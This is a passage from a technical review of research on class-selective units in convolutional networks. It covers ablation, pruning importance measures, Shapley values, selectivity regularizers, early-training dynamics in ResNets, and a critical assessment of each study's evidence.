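Testing units in groups doesn't always reveal hidden importance, however. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) tests whether neurons selective for speckle, a grainy kind of noise, have to change for a network to clean up images successfully. Restoring 36 such neurons together did not improve the reconstructed images in a comparison with six control sets. Redundancy among those 36 can't explain the result, though neurons outside the group may matter. These neurons are selective for a type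 of corruption rather than a class, so the parallel with class-selective units is loose.

### Measuring how replaceable a unit is

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, proposed a way to estimate redundancy without removing anything. They use activation maximization to make an image for a chosen unit, but also keep the average activation of the other units in its layer low. They then feed the finished image back through the network and compute

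representative substitution = units in the layer more active than the chosen unit / all units in the layer

If 16 of a layer's 64 units respond more strongly than the chosen unit to the image made for that unit, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means no other unit responds as strongly.

In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the more selective units had higher scores, so by this measure they were easier to replace. The correlation weakened with depth. In the fully connected layer just before the output, units were highly selective but their scores were mostly 0. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the relationship similarly appeared only in the shallow layers.

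This fits the 2018 result closely, since the negative correlation between selectivity and damage also came from early layers. But Chen and colleagues found no correlation in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They also compared the score with selectivity, not with damage from ablation, so they didn't test whether "replaceable" units are harmless to remove. A unit that is very active on another unit's ideal image may have larger activations in general.

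### What predicts importance better

Engineers who shrink networks need to know which units they can delete. One of the simplest ways to guess is to add up the absolute values of each filter's weights. Li and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. In most layers, removing the filters with the smallest sums reduced accuracy less than removing random filters, and this held in every layer when they removed 90% of the filters. Removing the filters with the largest sums made accuracy drop quickly. They ranked filters only within each layer, and the spread of the sums varied greatly between layers.

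How much a unit's weights change in training may also indicate its importance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* compares each unit's incoming weights before and after training, across 400 units in 20 small networks. Removing a unit tended to hurt performance more if its weights had moved further from their random starting distribution.

Large individual weights are a less dependable sign of importance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* found little overlap between large weights and important ones, but this may partly be noise, because zeroing one weight in a ResNet barely changes accuracy, which makes the importance ranking unreliable. The study's retraining experiment is more informative. After the researchers zeroed the largest tenth of the weights and held them at zero, ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 fell to about chance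 accuracy and did not recover in 20 epochs. Nearly all of this damage came from removing a narrow band of weights around the top 0.1%. The networks recovered almost fully when other bands of large weights were removed.

A better guide is the loss itself. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, estimate the effect of removing a feature map with

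estimated change in loss = | activation × gradient of the loss with respect to that activation |

If a unit's activation is 2 and the loss falls by 0.1 for each increase of 1 in activation, then clamping the activation to zero should raise the loss by about 0.2. Training already computes the gradients, so this estimate takes little extra computation. It guided pruning better than weight size or average activation did. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) refined the method in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* and reported rank correlations above 0.93 between its scores and a reliable estimate of true importance in networks trained on ImageNet.

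The gradient reflects how the later layers use a unit's output. A selectivity score does not, which is probably a large part of why it predicts damage so poorly. But the gradient only estimates the effect of removing one unit at a time, so a unit can look dispensable because another unit duplicates it.

### Sharing out credit with Shapley values

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, tackled interactions between units with a method from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members. Switch all the units off, switch them back on in a random order, and note how much performance changes when unit i joins the set S of units already on. The unit's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

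φᵢ = E[V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

V is any performance measure the researcher chooses. In the cats-and-dogs network, whichever duplicate is switched on first adds 50 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 25. In the exclusive-or pair, the first unit switched on adds nothing and the second adds 50, so each also has a value of 25. Each pair contributes 50 points in total, but single ablation gives 0 for each duplicate and 50 for each unit in the exclusive-or pair.

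Calculating the exact values would require testing every subset of units, which is impossible for a large network. Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders, skipped subsets too small to classify anything, and concentrated on units whose place among the top 100 was still uncertain. They switched a filter off by fixing its output at its mean.

They applied this to Inception-v3, a convolutional network with 17,216 filters, trained on ImageNet. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. They estimated the values on one half of the validation images and measured accuracy on the other, so chance in selecting the filters can't explain the drop.

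A network can therefore be robust to random ablation and still depend on a few units. The 2018 robustness results came from ablating units cumulatively in random order. This method reveals little about those few units because it averages over orders that mostly remove them late or scatter them among thousands of others.

Shapley values can also identify filters that matter to a single class. For each of four classes, including zebras and carousels, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy and looked among the rest for those that mattered to that class. Removing the top 40 sharply reduced recognition of the class and left overall accuracy intact. Ranking filters by Shapley value identified them more effectively than ranking by weight size, response size or the damage from removing each filter alone.

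The filters Ghorbani and Zou found suggest why a selectivity index would predict overall damage poorly, although their comparison did not include one. Filters important to overall accuracy were more common in early layers, where the top ones responded to properties that many classes share, such as white against black or vertical stripes. Filters important to a single class were more common in deeper layers. One of the top filters for zebras responded to diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells responded to people with bare arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

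## Training networks to have less or more selectivity

Ablating one unit or a group shows only what a trained network relies on. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether a network has to develop selective units at all by changing the training loss to penalize or reward selectivity.

If selectivity makes networks generalize worse, training with less of it should raise test accuracy. If networks need selective units to represent classes, accuracy should fall. If selectivity is only a by-product of training, accuracy shouldn't change. All three outcomes occurred, depending on the dataset and the strength of the penalty.

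### The selectivity regularizer

The new loss is

loss = −Σ y_c log(ŷ_c) − α μ

The sum is the ordinary cross-entropy, where ŷ_c is the probability the network gives class c, and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term is the selectivity regularizer, where μ is the network's mean selectivity index and α is the regularization scale. Because training lowers the loss, a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up.

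Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, so its cross-entropy is 0.69, and its mean selectivity is 0.35. If α is −1, its loss is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04. Reducing the mean selectivity to 0.22 would lower the loss by 0.13, as much as raising the probability of the correct class from 0.5 to 0.57. If α is −10, the same reduction would lower the loss by 1.3, and the network could reduce its total loss while becoming much less accurate.

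The mean is taken in two steps, first over the units in each layer and then over the layers:

μ = (1/L) Σ over layers [ (1/U) Σ over units in the layer SI ]

L is the number of convolutional layers, U is the number of feature maps in a layer, and SI is a map's selectivity index. Averaging within each layer and then across layers gives every layer equal weight, so one map in a layer of 64 counts eight times as much as one in a layer of 512. A single average over all maps would mostly reflect the deeper layers, which have more maps. The average excludes the output layer.

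During training, Leavitt and Morcos computed the index on each minibatch, the set of images used for one training step. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a minibatch had 4,096 images from 200 classes, or about 20 per class. Averages over so few images are noisy, and the index uses the highest of them, so noise alone can raise it. For example, if a unit has no class preference and its activation has a standard deviation of half its mean, the highest of its 200 class averages will typically be about 31% above the average of the rest, which gives an index of 0.31/2.31, or about 0.13. Penalizing the index therefore also penalizes a unit for varying between images for reasons unrelated to class.

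The reported selectivity values come from the whole test set, which has 50 images per class for Tiny ImageNet. The same unit would still score about 0.09 on that set, so a network with a mean selectivity of 0.10 may have less real selectivity than that.

### Training with less selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, and a 20-layer ResNet and a network closely based on VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks (five for ResNet50) from different random starting weights. The table shows how far they could reduce selectivity and how test accuracy changed.

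| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity without the penalty | Mean selectivity with it | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet (α = −1) | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet (α = −3) | 0.35 | 0.12 | None detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 |
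| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 |

The accuracy gain in ResNet18, from 51.57% to 53.60%, is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than 0.2 points either side, and every value of α tested between −0.1 and −2.5 improved accuracy significantly. Stronger penalties removed the gain, and once mean selectivity fell below about 0.10, accuracy dropped further and further below that of ordinary training. ResNet50 also gained more than 1 point, but the size of that gain is less certain because there were only five networks per setting.

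Neither network's accuracy improved on CIFAR-10. Leavitt and Morcos write that ResNet20 learns more than three times the selectivity it needs for its best accuracy, but this slightly overstates their result, because the loss of accuracy first became statistically significant when selectivity was reduced threefold, to 0.07. The 2.5-fold reduction in the table is the safer figure.

The penalty also affected training speed. Without it, ResNet18 typically took 35 epochs to reach 95% of its best accuracy. With α between −2 and 1, the typical time was as long as 51 epochs. The learning rate dropped at epochs 35 and 50, so the slower networks may have needed the second drop to reach that level.

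A network can classify images even when hardly any of its hidden units prefer a class. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this is possible because the classes differ in how units' activations vary together. The exclusive-or pair described earlier is an extreme case, in which each unit has a selectivity index of 0 but the two together identify the class perfectly.

### Training with more selectivity

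Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all four networks. ResNet18's accuracy dropped significantly even at the weakest setting, α = 0.1, and was about 25% at α = 5. ResNet20 lost 5 percentage points at α = 0.7. At a strength of 2, ResNet18 was about 6 points more accurate when selectivity was penalized than when it was rewarded.

That last comparison isn't quite even, because a penalty and a reward of equal strength don't change selectivity by equal amounts. Mean selectivity starts at 0.35, so a penalty can lower it by at most 0.35, while a reward can raise it by up to 0.65. But this doesn't explain why even the weakest reward did harm.

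Leavitt and Morcos checked several other explanations for the loss of accuracy, including dead units, which reduce the network's capacity. Stronger rewards did produce more dead units in ResNet20. They retrained it with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero, so that a unit can keep learning. This eliminated the dead units but barely reduced the loss of accuracy. In ResNet18, dead units never exceeded 3%, even at the strongest settings.

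Units could also have become selective by firing on only a handful of images, like unit C in the earlier example. In ResNet18, more than a tenth of units were silent on at least half of the images only at α = 10 and above, and accuracy had already dropped by more than 4 points at much lower α. In ResNet20 at α = 0.7, most units still responded to over 80% of images.

This check is limited because a feature map's average activation is above zero if the map is even slightly active at one position. A map could therefore respond strongly to a few images and very faintly to the rest, and still count as active on all of them.

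Nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once, so the reward for selectivity did not lock them into the class they preferred at the start. In ResNet18, units changed class about as often at α = 0.1 and 0.2 as in ordinary training, even though accuracy was already lower at those values. Phasing the reward in over the first five epochs slightly reduced the drop in accuracy.

Another explanation is that the reward doesn't depend on which classes the units prefer. If every unit in a layer responded only to cats, the layer would have a mean selectivity of 1 but couldn't tell the other classes apart. The experiments show that raising the index is harmful, but a layer whose units were just as selective and spread evenly over the classes might do better.

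### Could the selectivity have moved to combinations of units?

A network might satisfy the penalty without giving up any class information. Suppose there are four classes: cats, dogs, trucks and planes. Unit 1 outputs 1 for cats and dogs, unit 2 for cats and trucks, and unit 3 for cats and planes, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Each unit has a selectivity index of 0.5. But the weighted sum

(unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3 − 1) / 2

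is 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, so its index is 1. The next layer computes weighted sums anyway, so it can use this cat detector as easily as it could use a cat unit. Selectivity of this kind is called off-axis, because it belongs to a direction in activation space that doesn't line up with any single unit.

Leavitt and Morcos looked for it in two ways. The first was canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which takes two layers' activations on the same images and finds the weighted sums of each that correlate most strongly with each other. Their version summarizes the mismatch as a distance, which is 0 if one layer's activations are a rotation, or any other reversible linear transformation, of the other's.

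Two networks trained in the same way always differ somewhat. As a baseline, the researchers compared the 20 networks trained at a given α with one another, which gives 190 pairs. They also compared them with the 20 networks trained without the penalty, which gives 400 pairs. If the penalty only rotated the activations, the two sets of distances should be similar. The distances between penalized and ordinary networks were significantly larger at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at every strength except the weakest in ResNet18. These distances also grew with the strength of the penalty.

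So the penalty did more than rotate the activations. But CCA doesn't identify what else changed, and it could be something other than class selectivity. Also, if the penalty made networks more alike, the distances among penalized networks would shrink, making their distances to ordinary networks look large by comparison.

In the other test, Leavitt and Morcos looked for off-axis selectivity directly. For each layer, they searched for the rotation of activation space that gave the highest mean selectivity index along the new axes. They required the axes to stay at right angles, since otherwise all of them could end up pointing in the single most selective direction. They found the rotation with one set of images and measured selectivity on another.

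This search found less selectivity when the penalty was stronger, which supports the claim that the penalty reduced selectivity in general. However, the rotated axes were always more selective than the units, and in the last two convolutional layers the selectivity found by the search hardly changed with the strength of the penalty.

The result for the last layers is what one would expect from the design of a ResNet. Each class score is a weighted sum of the last layer's feature maps, averaged over positions. In an accurate network, each sum is high for images of its own class and low for images of other classes. The last layer must therefore have class-selective directions whatever the penalty does to single units, though it doesn't need class-selective units.

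Leavitt and Morcos call the selectivity found by this search an upper bound, but it could be too low. The search stops after at most 3,500 steps and may miss the best rotation. Rotated activations can also be negative, so the researchers subtracted each axis's minimum before computing the index, which can greatly reduce the result. For example, if an axis averages 1 on cats and 0 on everything else but reaches −3 on one unusual image, the subtraction changes the averages to 4 and 3, and the index falls from 1 to 1/7. The downward trend is therefore more informative than the absolute values.

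### Was lower selectivity the cause of the gain?

One of Leavitt and Morcos's own controls suggests that the extra 2 points in ResNet18 may have come from some effect of the penalty other than reduced selectivity. The gain therefore doesn't establish that selectivity had been hurting the network's performance.

In that control they penalized d-prime instead of the selectivity index:

d′ = (M − R) / √(½(σ²_M + σ²_R))

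M and R are the same averages as in the index, and the two σ² terms are the variances of the activations being averaged. Across units in ResNet18, d-prime and the index had a rank correlation of 0.83. Lowering d-prime did not improve accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, though it should also have helped if selectivity were harmful. Raising d-prime quickly reduced accuracy, as raising the index had.

Adding a constant to a unit's activations changes its selectivity index but not its d-prime. Unit A in the earlier example averages 2 on cats and 0.5 on other classes. Adding 1 to its activation on every image lowers its index from 0.6 to 0.33 without removing any information. A network can easily make roughly this change through the learned offsets in batch normalization.

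Some of the measured fall in selectivity may have come from higher baseline activity rather than weaker class preferences. Higher baseline activity can't explain the whole fall, because the penalty also lowered precision and mutual information, which don't change when a constant is added to a unit's activity.

The penalty's effect also depends on which layers it is applied to. When only the last three layers of ResNet18 were penalized, accuracy rose by less than half a point, and the gain had disappeared by α = −0.4. In ResNet20, penalizing the last three layers lowered accuracy. Penalizing only the first three layers improved accuracy in ResNet18 and had little or no effect in ResNet20. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers. This fits the 2018 ablation results for early layers on CIFAR-10.

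Work on other penalties is another reason for caution. *Statistical Characteristics of Deep Representations* (2018) tested twelve regularizers on many classification tasks. The regularizers often improved performance, but the study found no systematic relationship between performance and the statistical properties they were supposed to control. *Utilizing Class Information for Deep Network Representation Shaping* (2018) reports that penalties based on class information improved accuracy in almost all cases tested, on datasets including CIFAR-10. Each of these penalties also changed several properties of the activations at once.

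Almost any useful form of regularization might help on Tiny ImageNet. After Leavitt and Morcos set aside some images for validation, each class had only 450 training images, and ResNet18 with ordinary training misclassified nearly half of the test set. There was less room for improvement on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was already about 90%. Leavitt and Morcos kept the standard penalty on large weights at one value, so we can't tell from their results whether a stronger penalty would have produced the same 2-point gain.

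### The same penalty on ImageNet

If ordinary training generally produces too much selectivity, a mild penalty should help on other large datasets too. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) applied the regularizer to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Leavitt and Morcos co-authored the paper, so it extends their earlier work and is not an independent replication.

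At α = −1, the value that worked best for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Penalties of −10 and −20 reduced accuracy considerably when applied from the start of training, but much less when they began later. Rewarding selectivity during the first epochs also reduced accuracy, even at α = 1. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity on its own, which conflicts with the idea that ordinary training produces too much.

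Differences between the two sets of experiments could account for this. Ranadive and colleagues left the last group of layers out of the penalty. They also ran most of these comparisons for only 20 epochs, compared with 90 for the Tiny ImageNet networks, so a gain that appeared late in training would not have shown up.

The size of their minibatches may matter even more. They trained on 1,000 classes with 256 images per minibatch, so a typical minibatch had no images from about three-quarters of the classes and only one from most of the rest. If they computed the index on each minibatch, as the original method does, the class averages would mostly be activations on single images, and the penalty would discourage any unit from responding much more strongly to one image than to the others. The penalty did lower class selectivity as measured on the full validation set, but it targeted selectivity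 less directly than it did on Tiny ImageNet.

### How far the conclusion holds

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a convolutional network to classify images. The evidence that it isn't necessary is strongest for ResNet20. At a mean selectivity of about 0.01, at most about one unit in 80 could have an index above 0.8, even if all the others were at 0. The network still lost only about 2 points of accuracy, so it can't have depended on many selective units.

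The evidence from ResNet18 is weaker. Its mean selectivity index was 0.22 at its best accuracy, so up to about a quarter of the units could still have had an index above 0.8. The mean doesn't show whether the penalty weakened every unit's preference or removed selectivity from some units and left it in others. Accuracy fell when the penalty reduced selectivity further. The experiments on 200 classes therefore show that a network can do well with less selectivity than it normally learns, but not that it can do equally well with almost none.

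It is easier to show that selectivity is not sufficient for accuracy, since a network can clearly have very selective units and still be inaccurate. Raising selectivity above its natural level harmed every network tested, which is more informative. The claim that natural levels are themselves harmful has much less support, because it depends on gains in two networks on one dataset.

These results are also compatible with the damage to single classes that Zhou and colleagues found, because their networks were trained without the penalty.

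### Training units to have one meaning

Since 2020, researchers have asked a similar question about monosemantic units, which respond to a single recognizable concept. That concept doesn't have to be a class, so a unit that detects snow can be monosemantic without being very class-selective. Polysemantic units, by contrast, respond to several unrelated things.

*Learning from Emergence* (2023) introduces MEmeL, a training method that inhibits monosemantic neurons. BERT (a language model), Swin-Transformer (an image model) and ConvGRU (a recurrent network) performed as well as before or better with this method. Deactivating the neurons instead could make the network more monosemantic, perhaps because training strengthens the missing signal. Researchers therefore need to measure a method's effect on the units, even when it seems obvious. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) extends the approach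 to pretrained language models, using the Pythia family.

Language models also provide evidence for the opposite view. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) revisits the issue by looking at how strongly a model's features correlate with one another. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability research, cites work that found a positive correlation between monosemanticity and model capacity, and says it is unsettled whether to encourage or inhibit monosemanticity. The two findings are compatible. More capable models may have more monosemantic neurons because they have room for them, even if inhibiting those neurons in a given model improves its performance.

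Some researchers have trained the units in image classifiers to be easier to describe. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, added a learned gate that assigns each filter to one or a few classes. The gate lets the filter's activation through only when the image belongs to an assigned class. They report that this helps with locating objects and detecting adversarial images.

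*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trained each filter in a high layer to respond to one part of one kind of object, without labels for the parts. These filters were much easier to interpret than ordinary ones.

Both methods control what a filter responds to, whereas the selectivity reward only raises a score, without specifying which class the filter should respond to. The harm from the reward therefore doesn't show that every method of training specialized filters must reduce accuracy.

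A less direct approach is to arrange units on a simulated sheet and train neighbouring units to respond alike. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tested this on vision transformers trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. The neurons did not become more monosemantic, but the monosemanticity score used ImageNet classes as its concepts, so it could have missed neurons that had specialized for a texture or object part found in many classes.

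## When selective units appear during training

A network can do well with less class selectivity than it normally learns, so it is unclear why it learns so much. Ranadive and colleagues looked for the answer early in training. Most earlier studies had ablated units in finished networks or applied one penalty throughout training, so they could have missed a role that selective units play only at the start. The team tracked ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs of training on ImageNet and concluded that selective units in the early and middle layers are left over from the first few epochs, when training depends on them. Their measurements of selectivity over time are solid, but their evidence that training depends on it is weaker.

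### A peak in the first few epochs

A ResNet-50 has four modules in sequence, each made of several blocks. Each block outputs 256 feature maps in the first module, 512 in the second, 1,024 in the third and 2,048 in the fourth. After every epoch, Ranadive and colleagues measured the selectivity index of these maps on the 50,000 validation images and averaged it over each module.

Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In the first three modules it fell quickly over the next three to five epochs, then drifted towards stable levels of between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two and about 0.4 in the third. In the last module it stayed high, settling at about 0.7.

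The rise took much less than an epoch. In a separate run, the team saved the network every 1,000 training steps, with 128 images per step. Selectivity had risen in every module by step 2,000, when the network had seen about a fifth of the training images.

These early units may respond to features shared by many classes rather than detect single classes. On ImageNet, a unit can have a high selectivity index even if it responds equally to many classes, such as those often photographed against green backgrounds. After a few thousand training steps, a network seems more likely to have broad preferences like this than a preference for one breed of dog.

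The peak also depends on the network. Selectivity in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 settled at about the same levels as in ResNet-50, but it rose early only in their third and last modules. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that this is because the smaller networks have fewer layers and far fewer maps per layer.

Other work has found similarly fast changes in how networks separate classes. In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025), a small network learned to categorize images by two details, a dorsal fin and the lower end of a tail. The categories moved apart as soon as training with labels began and barely changed afterwards, much like selectivity in the last module of ResNet-50. *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues, 2023) reports a pattern closer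 to that of the first three modules, in which the classes separate quickly and then partly mix again more slowly.

Ranadive and colleagues call the selective units in a trained network a "vestige" of the early peak. Averages over whole modules can't establish this, because the units that are selective at epoch 90 may not be the ones that were selective at epoch 1. In the 2020 experiments, nearly all units changed their preferred class at least once during training. Tracking individual units from the peak to the end of training would test the claim directly.

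Early layers may become selective for simple visual features rather than for classes. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) tested a large vision transformer, saved at many points in its training, with striped patterns at 36 angles. The layers nearest the image became selective for particular angles very early in training, while the deepest layers gradually lost this selectivity. The transformer was trained on images with captions, and the study didn't measure class selectivity, so it can't show whether units give up a class preference as they become selective for an angle.

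### Removing selective units at different epochs

To learn when a network uses its selective units, Ranadive and colleagues ablated the maps of one module cumulatively, starting with the most selective. They repeated this at different epochs and compared it with ablation in random order. Because a network is much less accurate at epoch 1 than at epoch 90, they rescaled each accuracy curve so that the intact network always scored 100, then compared the areas under the curves.

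| Module | Most selective maps first, compared with random order | Change over training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First and third | Less damage at every epoch | Selective maps mattered more in the early epochs |
| Second | Less damage at every epoch | Same trend, but less clear |
| Last | More damage at every epoch | Selective maps remained important throughout |

Random ablation did about the same damage at every epoch, so the early networks weren't simply more fragile. But selective units were important early in training only compared with selective units later on. Even near the peak, removing the most selective maps in the first three modules did less harm than removing maps at random.

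The change over training may also arise because early and late ablations remove different kinds of unit. When average selectivity peaks, the top-ranked maps are probably more selective than those at epoch 90. Removing them may do more damage because they carry more class information.

Two features of the method affect the comparison with random order. The team clamped maps to zero, which may exaggerate the importance of unselective units. They also ranked maps from all the blocks of a module together, although later blocks were more selective in the third module and earlier blocks were more selective in the first. Removing the most selective maps first therefore partly means removing maps from some blocks before others. This is a smaller version of the pooling problem in the 2018 experiments.

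The result for the last module is easier to accept because the output layer computes class scores directly from that module's maps, so class-selective maps are useful there. The relationship between selectivity and damage reverses between the third module and the last, so a single answer for the whole network would be misleading.

### Starting the penalty at different times

Ablation can't show whether the early peak is necessary for training, so Ranadive and colleagues suppressed it with the selectivity regularizer from the 2020 experiments. They penalized selectivity only in the first three modules, because they expected the last one to need it, and varied when the penalty began. The table shows the results at α = −20, a very strong setting.

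| When the penalty was on | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
| --- | --- |
| From epoch 0 (random starting weights) onward | Much lower, with no recovery after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Almost the same |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by epoch 20 |

Starting the penalty at epoch 0 prevented the peak in selectivity. When the penalty started at epoch 1, the network had already trained for about 5,000 steps and become selective. Suppressing selectivity from then on did almost no harm, even though selectivity would normally have stayed high for a few more epochs. If there is a critical period, it therefore falls within the first epoch.

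Weaker penalties did less damage. At α = −1, the penalty made little difference, whether it began at epoch 0 or epoch 5. At α = −5, starting at epoch 0 was worse than starting at epoch 5, and at α = −10 it was much worse.

The result at −1 agrees with the 2020 finding that mild suppression is harmless. Ranadive and colleagues point out that a penalty of −20 did little harm from epoch 5 onward, whereas Leavitt and Morcos had found serious damage at much weaker settings. But those experiments differ in the layers penalized as well as the starting time, because the 2020 penalty usually covered every convolutional layer, including the last ones. Comparing epoch 0 with epoch 1 is fairer because only the starting time differs.

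Extra selectivity didn't help either. Ranadive and colleagues rewarded selectivity in the first three modules for four epochs at α = 10 and 20, which pushed the selectivity index close to 1 and made the networks much less accurate. Smaller rewards (α = 1 and 5) applied to all four modules also reduced accuracy, even when they lasted only one epoch.

The recovery in the last row of the table is hard to reconcile with a critical first epoch. In biology, and in some earlier work on neural networks, damage during a critical period is permanent. The network in that row trained under the penalty for its first four epochs and still caught up. The results in the table would also occur if a network needed some time without the penalty at any point in training. Ranadive and colleagues didn't try it, but researchers could separate these explanations by applying the penalty for four epochs, lifting it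 for one, and then applying it again for the rest of training.

### Why early selectivity might help

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a ResNet-50 is almost linear at the start of training. In a linear network, each layer outputs weighted sums of its input, so a stack of layers can compute no more than a single layer can. At this stage, they propose, all the layers learn the same crude class signals together. The shortcut connections carry selective features from the early modules to the later ones, which use them to classify images roughly at first. Once the later modules have learned something better, the early ones no longer need to be selective.

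The evidence for this is a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, it builds a table of how similar the layer's responses are to every pair of images, and then compares two layers' tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between one layer's responses to images i and j, after centering, and Lᵢⱼ is the corresponding similarity for the other layer. A CKA of 1 means the two layers have the same pattern of similarities. In six networks, the CKA between the first module and the later layers was high for the first few epochs and then fell to a low level.

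This fits the proposed mechanism, which the team presented as speculation, but doesn't confirm it. Because of the shortcut connections, neighbouring layers can have similar responses before the network has learned anything about classes. High CKA also doesn't prove that a network is linear. And if the later modules relied on selective maps in the earlier ones, removing those maps in the first epochs should have done more damage than removing random maps, but it did less. A better test would be to ablate the early selective maps during the first epoch and check whether the last module becomes less selective.

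*TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a language model, for one unit that responds selectively to the word "work". During the first 1,000 training steps, the unit was selective only in the lower layers, but its selectivity later spread upward to nearly all of them. This is only one unit, though, and its selectivity in the lower layers didn't fade as it does in ResNet-50.

Units might also become selective early without any copying between layers. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose weights are small at the start. The network's output is then so weak that the neurons hardly affect one another's training, and each one learns almost as if it were alone:

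du/dt = Φ(ω), dω/dt = tanh(u) ∇Φ(ω)

Here ω is the direction of a neuron's incoming weights, Φ(ω) measures how its response correlates with the target, and u controls its effect on the output. Since u starts at zero, tanh(u) is also zero and ω doesn't move at first. Then u takes the sign of the initial correlation, and ω turns in the direction that raises the correlation fastest if u is positive, or lowers it fastest if u is negative. Under the paper's assumptions, the neuron almost always ends up specialized. A ResNet-50 is far more complicated, so this is only a possible reason for the early rise in selectivity, and it doesn't explain why selectivity falls afterwards.

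### Is the loss of selectivity what does the damage?

A very strong penalty on a randomly initialized network could disrupt learning for reasons unrelated to class selectivity. A network that assigns equal probability to 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The stable levels of selectivity in the first three modules average about 0.3, so the penalty would add about 6 to the loss at α = −20 but only about 0.3 at α = −1.

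A network with random weights has no useful features to lose, so the easiest way to lower the total loss may be to make each map respond almost equally to every image. This leaves the later modules with little information about the image. The small minibatches make this more likely, because with so few images per class the penalty would discourage almost any variation between images. A network that has trained for an epoch already has useful features, and losing them would raise the cross-entropy loss.

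The 2020 results support this explanation. Leavitt and Morcos applied their penalty from the first step, so the ResNet20 that lost only about 2 points of accuracy with almost no selectivity probably never had a large early peak in selectivity. Its minibatches held about 26 images per class, so the penalty targeted class selectivity much more directly. Penalizing only the first three layers from the start also did no harm, so training does not always require early selectivity in the early layers.

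Strong penalties can also slow training. When Leavitt and Morcos used penalties stronger than −2 on ResNet18, networks took more than one and a half times as long as usual to approach their best accuracy, or the time varied widely. Most of the ImageNet comparisons lasted only 20 epochs, so slow learning could account for part of the gap, but it poorly explains why some networks had still not recovered after 60 epochs with the penalty on.

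The predictions of the penalized networks are another sign of general disruption. Ranadive and colleagues counted how often each network predicted each class and found that both suppressing and rewarding selectivity made networks heavily favour a few classes in the first epochs. A penalty of −20 from epoch 0 also harmed the smaller ResNets, whose first two modules have no early peak in selectivity to suppress. This also suggests general disruption, although their third module does have an early peak and the penalty covered it.

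Other changes also occur in this period. According to *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020), small subnetworks that can be trained on their own emerge in the earliest iterations or epochs, and the weight updates become confined to a small subspace. Ranadive and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, which found that some ordinary forms of regularization have little effect if they begin after the early phase. A penalty that matters only at the start is therefore not unusual.

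The damage must depend on the network's untrained state as well as the strength of the penalty, though. A penalty of −20 does almost no harm when it begins at epoch 1, even though it adds more to the loss then because selectivity is higher than at the start. The network may need selective units to begin learning, or almost any equally strong penalty might stop an untrained network from finding useful features.

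The best control for separating these two possibilities would be an equally strong penalty on something other than selectivity, such as the overall size of the activations, but Ranadive and colleagues didn't include one. If that penalty also did damage when applied from epoch 0 but not from epoch 1, the timing result would be weak evidence about selective units. Repeating the original experiment with several images of each class in every minibatch would show how much of the damage came from penalizing differences between single images.

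## Selectivity and robustness to altered images

The training experiments tested networks on clean images from the same source as the training images. A network can do well on those and still fail when a photograph is blurry or noisy. Leavitt and Morcos found in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) that training against selectivity makes a network better at handling such ordinary damage but easier to fool with deliberately altered images.

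### Average-case and worst-case changes

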